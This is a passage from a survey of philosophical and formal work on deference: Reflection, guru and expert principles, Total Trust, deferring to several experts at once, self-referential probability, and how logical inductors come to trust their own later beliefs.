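van Fraassen (1995) answered his critics without using Dutch books. He noted that most of their examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who knew that the Sirens' song would derange him. The commitment reading has something to say about Ulysses, who can refuse to endorse what he will think and have himself tied to the mast. It is less helpful to Joe, who has done nothing wrong by being forgetful and still needs to know how his future opinion bears on his present one.

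A more common reply is that Reflection applies only when your later self counts as an expert. This fits Gaifman's rule for deference over time, which rules out forgetting. But the restricted principle is trivially true if an "expert" is just anyone whose credences you should match, so it needs an independent account of what makes someone an expert.

### Gurus, and deferring to your past self

Elga supplies part of that account by separating two things you might defer to, a person's information and her judgment, meaning how well she responds to that information. He adapts Gaifman's term "expert" for someone to whom you defer on both. If you trust her judgment but know something she doesn't, you should treat her as a guru, which means matching the credence she would have if she knew it too:

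P(A | the advisor's function is Q) = Q(A | X)

X is your extra information. If a forecaster gives rain a 5% chance, but you have secretly been seeding the clouds, you should adopt her credence in rain conditional on the seeding. Joe should treat his future self the same way. Next year's Joe will give sushi 10%, but conditional on everything Joe remembers now, he would give it a credence near 1. For the train, Elga adds a correction for the time, so that you match what your later self would think given that exactly 55 minutes had passed.

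The guru formula doesn't help with Bob, because his problem is poor judgment. When drunk, he might know exactly how much he has had to drink and still be sure that he can drive. Elga thinks that we should rarely defer completely to anyone's judgment. For example, if a forecaster predicted a storm of eggplants, you would conclude that she had lost her mind. With ordinary advisors, we first have to decide how good their judgment is, and Elga offers no general method for doing so.

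Wolfgang Spohn looks at forgetting from the other end. If your later self is the worse informed of the two, then your later self should defer to you:

P₁(A | P₀ = Q) = Q(A)

If Joe finds a diary entry next year saying that he was 99% sure he had sushi that day, he should then be 99% sure too. The same principle applies to Bob, who at midnight should go by what he thought at six o'clock about his driving. Spohn combines this principle with Reflection into a single rule that you should defer to whichever of your two credence functions you consider superior.

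The combined rule assumes that every change of opinion is for the better or for the worse. Spohn defends this by arguing that truth is the only standard for credences. Mixed changes are harder, as when you learn that you have a date with the president on Friday and forget that you had already agreed to meet the vice-president at the same time. Spohn treats this as two successive changes, but if the forgetting comes first, neither your original state nor your final one has all the information. He leaves this case open. Elga's formula handles it from the earlier point of view if your later judgment is sound and you can state what you will forget, because you can then condition your later credences on that information.

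### Experts who are not sure of themselves

In the fire alarm case, if the alarm stays silent, your later self gives probability 1/2 to a world with a fire, and in that world her credence in a fire would be 1. She is therefore uncertain about her own credence function, which makes her a modest expert.

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, argue that modest experts are common. The best-informed person in the room may not be sure that she is. On some theories, objective chances depend on the whole pattern of events, including future ones, so the current chances may give some probability to a future that would have made them different. The credences your evidence supports can also be modest, because the evidence may leave you unsure what it supports.

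Christensen and Elga illustrated the last possibility with an unmarked clock whose minute hand moves in one-minute jumps. Suppose that from across the room you can tell its position only to within a minute. If it points to 12:17, the ideal credences might be 1/3 each for 12:16, 12:17 and 12:18. But if it points to 12:16, the ideal credences would be centred on 12:16. So someone with the ideal credences would be unsure which credences are ideal. *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock* objects that ideal agents are subject to random but never systematic error, and that Christensen and Elga ignore this. Even if the objection succeeds, it affects only one source of modesty, and a human expert's modesty doesn't depend on that source.

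The smallest example of a modest expert needs two worlds. Suppose you give each world 1/2, and consider two experts:

| If the actual world is | The hesitant expert gives world 1 | The misleading expert gives world 1 |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| World 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

You cannot globally defer to the hesitant expert, even though she always leans towards the truth. She has credences (0.8, 0.2) only in world 1, so given that she has them, your credence in world 1 is 1, while hers is 0.8. She fails the self-certainty condition in Gaifman's Theorem 2.

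Elga's 2013 solution, New Reflection, applies the guru idea to this gap. When you suppose that the expert has the function Q, you are supposing something that she doesn't know for sure. You should therefore match the credences that she would have after learning it:

P(A | the expert's function is Q) = Q(A | the expert's function is Q)

After learning that her function is (0.8, 0.2), the hesitant expert would be certain of world 1, as you are, so New Reflection allows you to defer to her.

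But New Reflection also allows you to defer to the misleading expert. She has the function (0.2, 0.8) only in world 1, and after learning that this is her function, she too would be certain of world 1. The principle constrains only what you think of her credences after this correction, so it allows them to be wrong every time before it. She also meets the averaging condition from Gaifman's Lemma 1, as did the forecaster who was always certain and always wrong.

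### Total Trust

Dorst and colleagues propose a principle between these two, which they call Total Trust. Let X be any quantity that has a value in each world, such as tomorrow's rainfall or the payout of a bet. An estimate of X is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. Total Trust requires that, for every X and every threshold t, your estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate is at least t, is also at least t.

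Total Trust accepts the hesitant expert. Suppose X is x₁ in world 1 and x₂ in world 2, with x₁ at least as large as x₂. Her estimate is 0.8x₁ + 0.2x₂ in world 1 and 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂ in world 2. If t is no higher than her estimate in world 2, both worlds pass the threshold, and your estimate is (x₁ + x₂)/2, which is at least t. If t lies between her two estimates, only world 1 passes, and your estimate is x₁, which is also at least t. The same argument works with the worlds reversed. Total Trust rejects the misleading expert, as we can see by letting X be 1 in world 1 and 0 in world 2. Her estimate is at least 0.8 only in world 2, where X is 0, so your estimate falls below the threshold.

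Total Trust tolerates modesty because it constrains you in only one direction. Learning that the hesitant expert's estimate is high may tell you something she doesn't know, but this pushes your estimate further up, which the principle allows. Total Trust also lets you keep some of your own information. In *Local Trust*, a better forecaster, Alice, gives an event 75%, and your best estimate after hearing this is 70%, but you would still rather use her credences than the ones you had before.

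The principle has to cover quantities as well as claims. Dorst had earlier proposed a version for claims alone, including conditional ones, but he and his colleagues found a counterexample with three worlds. Your credences are 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, and the expert's are:

- (0.45, 0.10, 0.45) in world 1
- (0.15, 0.70, 0.15) in world 2
- (0.30, 0.10, 0.60) in world 3

You satisfy the earlier principle. Suppose a bet wins $29 in world 1, loses $3 in world 2 and loses $13 in world 3. The expert would take it in every world, because her expected gain is always positive ($6.90, $0.30 or $0.60). But your own credences give the bet an expected loss of $0.26.

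Their main argument for Total Trust is that, when there are finitely many worlds, you totally trust an expert if and only if, for every decision with finitely many options, you expect to do at least as well by letting her choose as by picking any option yourself. For example, suppose the misleading expert, whom you don't totally trust, must choose for you between 79 cents and a ticket that pays $1 in world 1. In world 1 she values the ticket at 20 cents and takes the cash. In world 2 she values it at 80 cents and takes the ticket, which pays nothing. You expect 39.5 cents if she chooses and 79 cents if you take the cash yourself.

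The buy-back scheme in van Fraassen's betting argument still guarantees a bookmaker a profit if you plan to adopt the hesitant expert's credences. He sells you a ticket on world 1 for $1, then buys it back for 80 cents if your later credence in world 1 is 0.8 and refunds it otherwise. This works only because he withholds the 80-cent offer when your later credence is 0.2. If he had to make the same offer in both worlds, you would sell him a worthless ticket for 80 cents in world 2. Dorst and colleagues prove that a bookmaker whose offers don't vary in this way can guarantee a profit if and only if Total Trust fails. They are inclined to think that losing to a bookmaker whose offers do vary doesn't show irrationality, though they say the issue needs more discussion.

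Their second argument concerns accuracy. On the Brier score, which measures inaccuracy by squared distance from the truth, your credence of 0.5 in world 1 scores 0.25 whichever world is actual. The hesitant expert scores 0.04, and the misleading expert 0.64. More generally, you totally trust an expert if and only if you expect her estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure. A measure counts as reasonable if every probability function's own estimates have higher expected accuracy, calculated with that function, than any fixed alternative. Molinari's *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) gives a more direct proof that scores a whole credence function at once, by adding up the sizes of its mistakes about which gambles are worth taking.

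The accuracy argument for Total Trust relies on every measure of accuracy, but some philosophers hold that the Brier score is the only correct one, and it isn't enough on its own. Suppose your credences in three worlds are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The expert's credences are 0.9, 0.1 and 0 if world 1 or 2 is actual, and the same as yours if world 3 is. You expect her Brier score to be at least as good as yours on every claim. Yet given that she is at least 90% confident of world 1, you are only 80% confident of it, and Total Trust requires at least 90%. Anyone who accepts only the Brier score must therefore base the case for Total Trust on decisions.

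Weatherson shows that the decision argument also has a limit when there are infinitely many worlds. In one of his examples, an expert satisfies Total Trust but in every world picks an option that pays nothing there, although each option has a positive expected value in advance. This example needs infinitely many options and unlimited payouts, and he concedes that such models are less useful. In another example, with bounded payouts and finitely many options, you should let the expert decide even though Total Trust fails. It fails only when you condition on a coin never landing tails, which has probability zero. Gaifman's axioms don't apply to such events, so a version of Total Trust with the same restriction would still hold in this example.

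Total Trust also has a structural test, comparable to Gaifman's Theorem 2. With finitely many worlds, two conditions are necessary and sufficient:

- Your credence function is a weighted average of the functions that you think the expert might have.
- Each of those functions is a weighted average of what it would become after learning that it is the expert function and of the other functions that it thinks the expert might have.

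The hesitant expert passes because (0.8, 0.2) is a weighted average of (1, 0) and (0.2, 0.8), with weights 3/4 and 1/4. The misleading expert fails because every average of (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.2) assigns world 1 more than 0.2. The first condition allows any weights that work, so Lemma 1 no longer holds. If your credence in world 1 is 0.7, you can totally trust the hesitant expert even though you expect her credence to be 0.62. You could not if your credence were 0.9, because hers is never above 0.8.

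Weatherson warns that the better-informed of two modest experts can be the worse one to trust with a bet. In one example, three worlds are equally likely, and a bet pays 3 in world 1, 9 in world 2 and −6 in world 3. The first expert learns "1 or 3" in world 1 and the exact world otherwise. The second learns nothing in world 1, "2 or 3" in world 2, and the exact world in world 3. The first always knows at least as much as the second, but takes the bet only in world 2, for an expected gain of 3. The second takes it in worlds 1 and 2, for an expected gain of 4. Deferring to either expert is still better than deciding without information.

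### Two experts at once

Deferring to two experts can be impossible even when both are certain of themselves. In 2018, Gallow, in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, considered two forecasters, Al and Bert, and four plausible conditions:

- You are not certain that their forecasts will agree.
- Given only that Al's forecast is a, your credence in rain is a.
- Given only that Bert's forecast is b, your credence in rain is b.
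- Given both forecasts, your credence is αa + βb, where the weights α and β are fixed, positive and add up to 1.

No probability function satisfies all four. Given Al's forecast a, your credence is a, but it must also equal the average of the credences you would have after hearing Bert as well, which is αa plus β times the forecast you expect from Bert. The two are equal only if you expect Bert's forecast to be a. By the same argument, given Bert's forecast b, you expect Al's to be b. The expected values of ab, a² and b² are therefore all equal, so the expected value of (a − b)² is zero, and you must be certain that Al and Bert agree.

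Letting the weights vary doesn't always help. Suppose a friend tells you that both forecasters announced 1/3, but can't remember whether each figure was for rain or for no rain. Each forecast for rain is then 1/3 or 2/3. You reach a contradiction if you defer to Al and Bert separately and also adopt their forecast when they agree, and the weights make no difference when they agree. Gallow suspects that the mistake is to defer to each forecaster individually. He suggests one set of credences in which you average the two forecasts if you know both, but have a credence of 5/12 if you know only Al's forecast of 1/3. Alternatively, you could rank the experts and follow Al whenever they disagree.

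Wroński and Gyenis (2024), in *How to Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, extend the impossibility to more methods of combining opinions. They also find it odd that, under Gallow's conditions, whether you can trust one expert depends on features of the other. Varying the weights can sometimes succeed, as in Weatherson's infinite case, where you defer to each expert and your credence still falls between theirs. In that case, the claim is that the sum of three independent, normally distributed quantities is positive. One expert knows the first quantity and the other knows the first two, but a coin toss decided which expert knows more. The more extreme forecast probably comes from the better-informed expert, so you give it more weight. If only finitely many forecasts were possible, some forecast could come only from the better-informed expert, and you would adopt it on hearing it.

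Agolli (2026) argues in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* that an AI agent's self-assessment should not automatically veto its conclusions, because the process that decides which conclusions to keep may use information about errors that the self-assessment lacks. A negative assessment could still be a reason to check the conclusion further.

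## When an agent's language can describe its own probabilities

Gaifman's system has no liar paradox because his operator applies to events, not to sentences. To imitate the liar ("this sentence is not true"), we would need an event A made up of exactly the worlds where the expert gives A a probability below 1, and the axioms don't guarantee that such an event exists.

Such an event can exist by accident. For the forecaster who is always certain and always wrong, it rains exactly when she gives rain probability 0, so "rain" is the event that her probability for rain is below 1. This is consistent, but it stops anyone from deferring to her. Suppose A is an event of this kind and the agent obeys the weak axiom. Given that the expert's probability for A is 1, the agent's credence in A should be 1, but A is then false. The agent must therefore be certain that the expert's probability is below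 1, which means being certain of A. By Lemma 1, this credence of 1 is the average of the expert's possible probabilities, so the agent must also be certain that the expert's probability is 1. This is a contradiction, so no HOP that obeys the weak axiom contains such an event. But in a language that can quote its own sentences, we can always construct the corresponding sentence, so the principles of deference can't hold in full.

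### Sentences about their own probability

Kurt Gödel showed how to give every sentence of a formal language a code number. A language that can describe arithmetic can then describe its own sentences. We can add a symbol Prob to such a language, so that Prob('φ') stands for the agent's probability for the sentence φ. Here 'φ' stands for φ's code number.

Self-reference comes from the diagonal lemma. For any property F that the language can express, some sentence G is provably equivalent to "'G' has property F". To construct G, let D(x) be the formula "the sentence you get by putting the number x into formula number x has property F", and let d be the code number of D(x). Then D(d) is true if and only if the sentence you get by putting d into formula number d has property F. That sentence is D(d) itself, so D(d) is the G we need.

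If F is "is not true", then G is the liar sentence. Alfred Tarski concluded that no consistent theory of this kind can contain its own truth predicate, a symbol True for which True('φ') is equivalent to φ for every sentence φ. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, a 2013 announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes two standard responses. One is to discuss a language's truths only in a separate language. The other is to accept that some sentences are neither true nor false. But then many harmless sentences about the language also become undefined, and no predicate in the language can identify the undefined sentences.

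Probability offers another way out, because a paradoxical sentence might have a probability somewhere in the middle. But exact self-knowledge is still impossible. Suppose an agent's credence function P meets the following condition for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < Prob('φ') < b) = 1

Let G be equivalent to "Prob('G') < 1". If P(G) is below 1, the agent is certain that Prob('G') < 1, which is equivalent to G, so P(G) is 1. If P(G) is 1, the agent is certain of G and therefore that Prob('G') < 1, so by the condition P(G) is below 1. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no credence in G is possible under the condition.

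### Certainty short of exactness

The paper that MIRI was announcing was *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. They kept one direction of the condition, now called the outer reflection principle:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Prob('φ') < b) = 1.

They also required P to be coherent. A model is a mathematical structure that makes every sentence of the language true or false, so models correspond to Gaifman's worlds. P is coherent if there is a probability measure over models such that, for every sentence φ, P(φ) is the measure of the set of models in which φ is true. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues credit Gaifman with first formalising this kind of coherence, in 1964.

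Dropping the other direction lets the agent be certain of a false claim about its own credences, but only if the error is smaller than every positive amount. If the agent gives positive probability to "Prob('φ') is at most b", then P(φ) is at most b, because if P(φ) were above b, the agent would be certain that Prob('φ') > b.

To see how this handles paradox, let G be equivalent to "Prob('G') < 0.3". If P(G) were above 0.3, the agent would be certain that Prob('G') > 0.3, so G would have probability 0. If P(G) were below 0.3, the agent would be certain of G. So P(G) must be exactly 0.3. The agent is then certain that its credence in G is between 0.2999 and 0.3001, or within any narrower interval around 0.3. But it gives probability 0.3 to the claim that its credence is below 0.3, and 0.7 to the claim that it isn't.

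This requires some models in which Prob('G') is below 0.3 by an infinitesimal, a positive quantity smaller than 1/n for every ordinary whole number n. Theories in first-order logic, the usual language of mathematics, can't rule out such models.

Christiano and his co-authors proved that a coherent P satisfying the principle exists. Start with a consistent theory that doesn't mention Prob, and let S be the set of coherent functions that give its axioms probability 1. For each P in S, list every true claim about P of the form a < Prob('φ') < b. Let f(P) be the set of all functions in S that are certain of everything on this list. A function satisfies the outer principle if it belongs to its own set f(P). Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there is one, because:

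- S is compact, and any mixture of functions in S is also in S.
- f(P) is never empty. We can take a model of the theory, interpret Prob as P, and give probability 1 to whatever is true there.
- A mixture of two functions in f(P) is also in f(P), since both are certain of everything on the list.
- f(P) behaves well under limits. If P(φ) is strictly between a and b, so is the value that any sufficiently close function gives φ, and certainty about the interval carries over to the limit.

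The last step depends on the strict inequalities, because if the interval included its endpoints, P(φ) could equal b while functions arbitrarily close to P assigned φ a value slightly above b.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) similarly uses Kakutani's theorem to prove that reflective oracles exist. These oracles answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle.

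The outer principle and Gaifman's axioms address different things. Each model interprets Prob as some function, so together the models provide a kind of kernel. The outer principle requires these functions to equal P up to infinitesimals, except on a set of models with probability zero. In a HOP this is the uninformative case, whereas Gaifman's agent is usually unsure what the expert thinks and defers conditionally.

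The outer principle also does not imply Gaifman's weak axiom. In the example above, the agent gives probability 0.7 to "Prob('G') is at least 0.3". If that claim is true, G is false, so the agent's credence in G conditional on it is 0. The weak axiom would require at least 0.3.

### What a reflective agent cannot believe about itself

An agent can satisfy the outer principle without believing that it does. Let R be the claim, written in the agent's own language, that its credence function P is coherent and satisfies the reflection principle. The part of R about reflection is called the inner reflection principle. If P is coherent and satisfies the outer principle, P(R) must be zero.

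The proof uses a sentence G that is equivalent to "Prob('G') < 1". By the same argument as for 0.3, P(G) is 1. Suppose that Prob('G') is below 1 in some model where R is true. By the inner principle, the claim "Prob('G') < 1" has probability 1 in that model, and by coherence so does G, which contradicts the supposition. So Prob('G') is 1 in every model where R is true, which makes G false in those models. Since P(G) is 1, P gives zero probability to the models where G is false, and therefore to R.

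An agent that satisfies the outer principle can still be certain that its credences are coherent, but it must then be certain that they violate the reflection principle. Some coherent functions assign probability 1 to both parts of R, but they don't satisfy the outer principle. The conflict disappears if we require only accuracy on average. For suitable bounded quantities X, there is a coherent agent whose estimate of its own estimate of X equals its estimate of X, and who is certain that it has this property. This is Lemma 1 with the agent as its own expert.

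The outer principle also conflicts with another condition that Gaifman proposed in 1964, that a reasoner's credence in a universal claim should approach 1 as it checks more instances. With the same G, for each whole number n, the agent is certain that Prob('G') is above 1 − 1/n. If this held for every n, Prob('G') would be 1, and the agent is certain that it isn't. So the agent is certain of every instance and also certain that the universal claim is false.

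The existence proof gives no method for calculating P. *A limit computable self reflective distribution* partly fills this gap with a function that satisfies the outer principle about its own defining formula. A program can compute the function to any precision if it has a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that reveals whether any program will eventually stop. The program starts by searching for a proof that it will not behave in some particular way. If it finds one, it behaves that way. A consistent theory therefore can't rule out any finite pattern of behaviour, and the fixed-point argument depends on this. The drawback is that the theory can prove very little about the function.

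The oracle is necessary because no ordinary program can compute a coherent function over a theory that includes arithmetic. With such a program, we could calculate P(φ) closely enough to rule out either 0 or 1 for every sentence φ. We could then mechanically separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which is impossible.

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) describes a related limit on the probability functions that Gaifman studied with Marc Snir in 1982. These functions interpret arithmetic using the ordinary whole numbers, so they give every arithmetical truth probability 1. No formula of arithmetic can define such a function over the whole language, because that formula would also define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. The self-reflective function avoids this limit because it can give probabilities between 0 and 1 to arithmetical truths that its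 theory cannot prove.

### Deferring about sentences that mention the expert

Catrin Campbell-Moore's *How to express self-referential probability* (2015) does not assign a sharp probability to every sentence. It extends Saul Kripke's theory of truth, in which some sentences are neither true nor false. For a paradoxical sentence, the only bounds on its probability may be 0 and 1. Campbell-Moore also argues that introspection should be stated with a truth predicate, so that if it is true that the probability of φ is at least r, the agent is certain of this. The condition then doesn't apply where the claim about probability has no truth value. This avoids the contradiction but brings back the undefined sentences that Christiano and his co-authors wanted to avoid.

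In *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022), Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb keep classical logic and ask which principles an agent's theory of its own credences can contain. Their basic system has the usual laws of probability and a rule that anything the system proves has probability 1. They show that adding the principle "if φ has probability 1, then it has probability 1 that φ has probability 1" produces a contradiction, as does adding the corresponding principle for probabilities below 1. The converse of the first principle, which says that φ has probability 1 if the agent is certain that it does, is consistent.

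These results apply to principles adopted as axioms, which the agent must be certain of. Cieśliński and colleagues note that an introspection principle might still be true of an agent's credences without being an axiom. This difference resembles the one between the outer and inner principles.

They also consider a version of their system for countably infinite sums of probabilities. It is consistent, but it proves every instance of some claim about the whole numbers and also proves that the general claim is false. They consider this almost as bad as inconsistency. The same objection applies to an agent that satisfies the outer principle, given what it believes about Prob('G'). One could reply that the agent's errors about itself are too small to matter in any decision.

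Cieśliński and colleagues prove that their system becomes inconsistent if one adds the same-time version of Reflection. This version says that your credence in A, given that your present credence in A is r, should be r, and van Fraassen thought it was uncontroversial. The proof resembles the argument about HOPs at the start of this section, except that here the diagonal lemma guarantees that the troublesome sentence exists. We therefore have to reject the principle, whereas in a HOP we conclude that the troublesome event doesn't exist.

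They argue that this also counts against van Fraassen's original principle, because someone who learns nothing for a while will have the same credences at the end of that period as at the start. This argument works only if you are certain in advance that your credences won't change, because the principle applies to your present beliefs about your later credences.

Campbell-Moore's proof about intervals doesn't need that assumption. It concerns what is essentially Gaifman's weak axiom, with your later self as the expert, and the argument works for any expert. Consider this sentence:

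Tonight the forecaster will give this sentence a probability below 0.5.

Given that her probability is at least 0.5, the sentence is false, so your credence in it is 0, but the weak axiom requires at least 0.5. You can avoid this conflict only by being certain that her probability will be below 0.5. But then you are certain of the sentence, and the weak axiom requires a credence of at most 0.5. So no coherent credences satisfy the weak axiom for this sentence, and the same argument rules out Total Trust. The forecaster is not at fault, because you can work out from any number she chooses whether the sentence is true, and she can't choose a number that matches what you then know.

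### Beliefs as market prices

All these agents are logically omniscient. They give probability 1 to any mathematical truth that follows from their axioms, because it holds in every model. The same is true in a HOP, where the digits of π are the same in every world. A real reasoner may be unsure whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 and may become surer by thinking longer. Garrabrant and colleagues developed logical induction to describe such a reasoner.

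On each day n, a logical inductor gives sentences probabilities Pₙ, which we can treat as prices. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if false. A slow process of deduction produces theorems. The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient trader with a limited tolerance for risk can make unlimited profits from these prices. A trader is efficient if the time needed to calculate its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. This criterion weakens the usual ban on Dutch books, which would require the reasoner to know every logical fact that a bookmaker might know.

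Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the criterion. It combines the traders into a single firm that would make unlimited profits if any efficient trader could. Each day, the algorithm looks for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. A rule could raise the price of every share the firm wants to buy and lower the price of every share it wants to sell, within the limits of $0 and $1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which Kakutani's generalises, guarantees prices that this rule would leave unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't profit. The algorithm approximates these prices closely enough to limit the firm's gain to 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, or $1 over all days.

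Brouwer's theorem requires the traders' orders to vary continuously with the prices. For example, a trader may not buy a share whenever its price is below 50 cents and abruptly switch to selling at 50 cents. This restriction also keeps liar sentences from causing trouble.

The introspection theorem concerns sequences of sentences φ₁, φ₂, …, one for each day, that an efficient program can write out. If Pₙ(φₙ) lies inside an interval by more than a small margin, the inductor is almost certain on day n that it lies there. If Pₙ(φₙ) lies outside by more than the margin, the inductor is almost certain that it doesn't. Both the margin and the doubt shrink towards zero as n grows. Unlike the outer principle, this works in both directions, but it guarantees nothing about values within the margin of an endpoint, or about any particular day.

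For a paradoxical sequence, let χₙ be equivalent to "on day n, the price of χₙ is below 80 cents". By the paradox resistance theorem, the price approaches 80 cents. Traders who could tell that the price would be lower would buy, because the share would pay $1, and those who could tell that it would be higher would sell. The price gets so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can find a pattern in whether it is above or below. The outer principle also requires 0.8 for such a sentence, but the inductor doesn't need infinitesimals, because each day's price is an ordinary number and the errors shrink toward zero over time.

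### Trusting later prices

The theorem on expected future expectations relates the inductor's current estimates to its predictions of its later ones. Let Eₙ(X) be its estimate on day n of a quantity X between 0 and 1, and let f(n) be a later day. For any efficiently computable sequence of such quantities Xₙ, the difference between Eₙ(Xₙ) and Eₙ("E_f(n)(Xₙ)") shrinks to zero as n grows. In particular, the inductor's credence in φₙ on day n approaches its estimate, on the same day, of what its credence in φₙ will be on day f(n).

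This is an approximate form of Gaifman's averaging equation (Lemma 1), with two important differences. In Gaifman's theory, the later self has gained information that distinguishes between possible worlds, whereas the inductor's later self may only have spent more time on mathematics. Gaifman also derived the equation from his weak axiom, but for a logical inductor it holds approximately even where that axiom fails.

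The self-trust theorem is the counterpart of the weak axiom. Roughly, the inductor's credence in φ, given that its later credence in φ will be above p, is at least p. But the theorem replaces the condition "above p" with a weight. The weight is 0 if the later credence is p or lower, 1 if it is at least p + δ for some small δ, and in between it rises steadily from 0 to 1. In the limit of large n, the theorem guarantees that:

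Eₙ(truth value of φ × weight) ≥ p × Eₙ(weight)

If the estimated weight stays well above zero, dividing both sides by it gives something like a conditional credence. Applying the theorem to "not φ" gives a similar upper bound. A more general theorem in the same paper covers quantities as well as sentences, and it implies an approximate form of Total Trust with the same gradual threshold.

A liar sentence shows why the threshold has to be gradual. Let φₙ be equivalent to "on day f(n), my credence in φₙ will be below 0.5". If the later credence is at least 0.5, φₙ is provably false, so the inductor's credence in φₙ conditional on that should be close to 0. With a sharp threshold at 0.5, self-trust would require this conditional credence to be at least 0.5.

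The gradual threshold removes the conflict because the later credence will be very close to 0.5. If p is 0.49 and δ is 0.005, any such credence gets the full weight of 1, whether it is above or below 0.5. The inductor's present credence in φₙ is about 0.5, which satisfies the theorem. If p is 0.5, the weight is 0 whenever φₙ is true, because φₙ is true only when the later credence is below 0.5. The left side is then 0, and the theorem holds because the inductor also expects almost no weight above 0.5. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that the inductor has very low credence in φₙ given that its later credence is exactly 0.5, but about 0.5 given that its later credence is extremely close to 0.5.

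These guarantees are asymptotic, and Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm is impractical. It may take a very long time to reach good beliefs about any particular pattern.

### Gaifman's influence

Gaifman's clearest influence on this work comes from his earlier papers on the probabilities of logical sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues credit his 1964 paper for the idea of coherence and for the condition on universal claims. They also cite his 1982 paper with Snir among the sources for the requirement that reasoners avoid extreme credences without proof. Their 2017 summary paper cites both papers but not the 1986 theory. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic*, which builds on the 2013 paper, uses the name "Gaifman coherence".

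Garrabrant and colleagues could not meet both of Gaifman's conditions from 1964, because no computable method of refining beliefs can be coherent in the limit and also satisfy his condition on universal claims. Suppose the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent and a logical inductor reasons from them. For any computable function g, however fast it grows, the inductor's credence on day n that no proof of a contradiction has g(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as n grows. But its credence that there is no such proof of any length never approaches 1.
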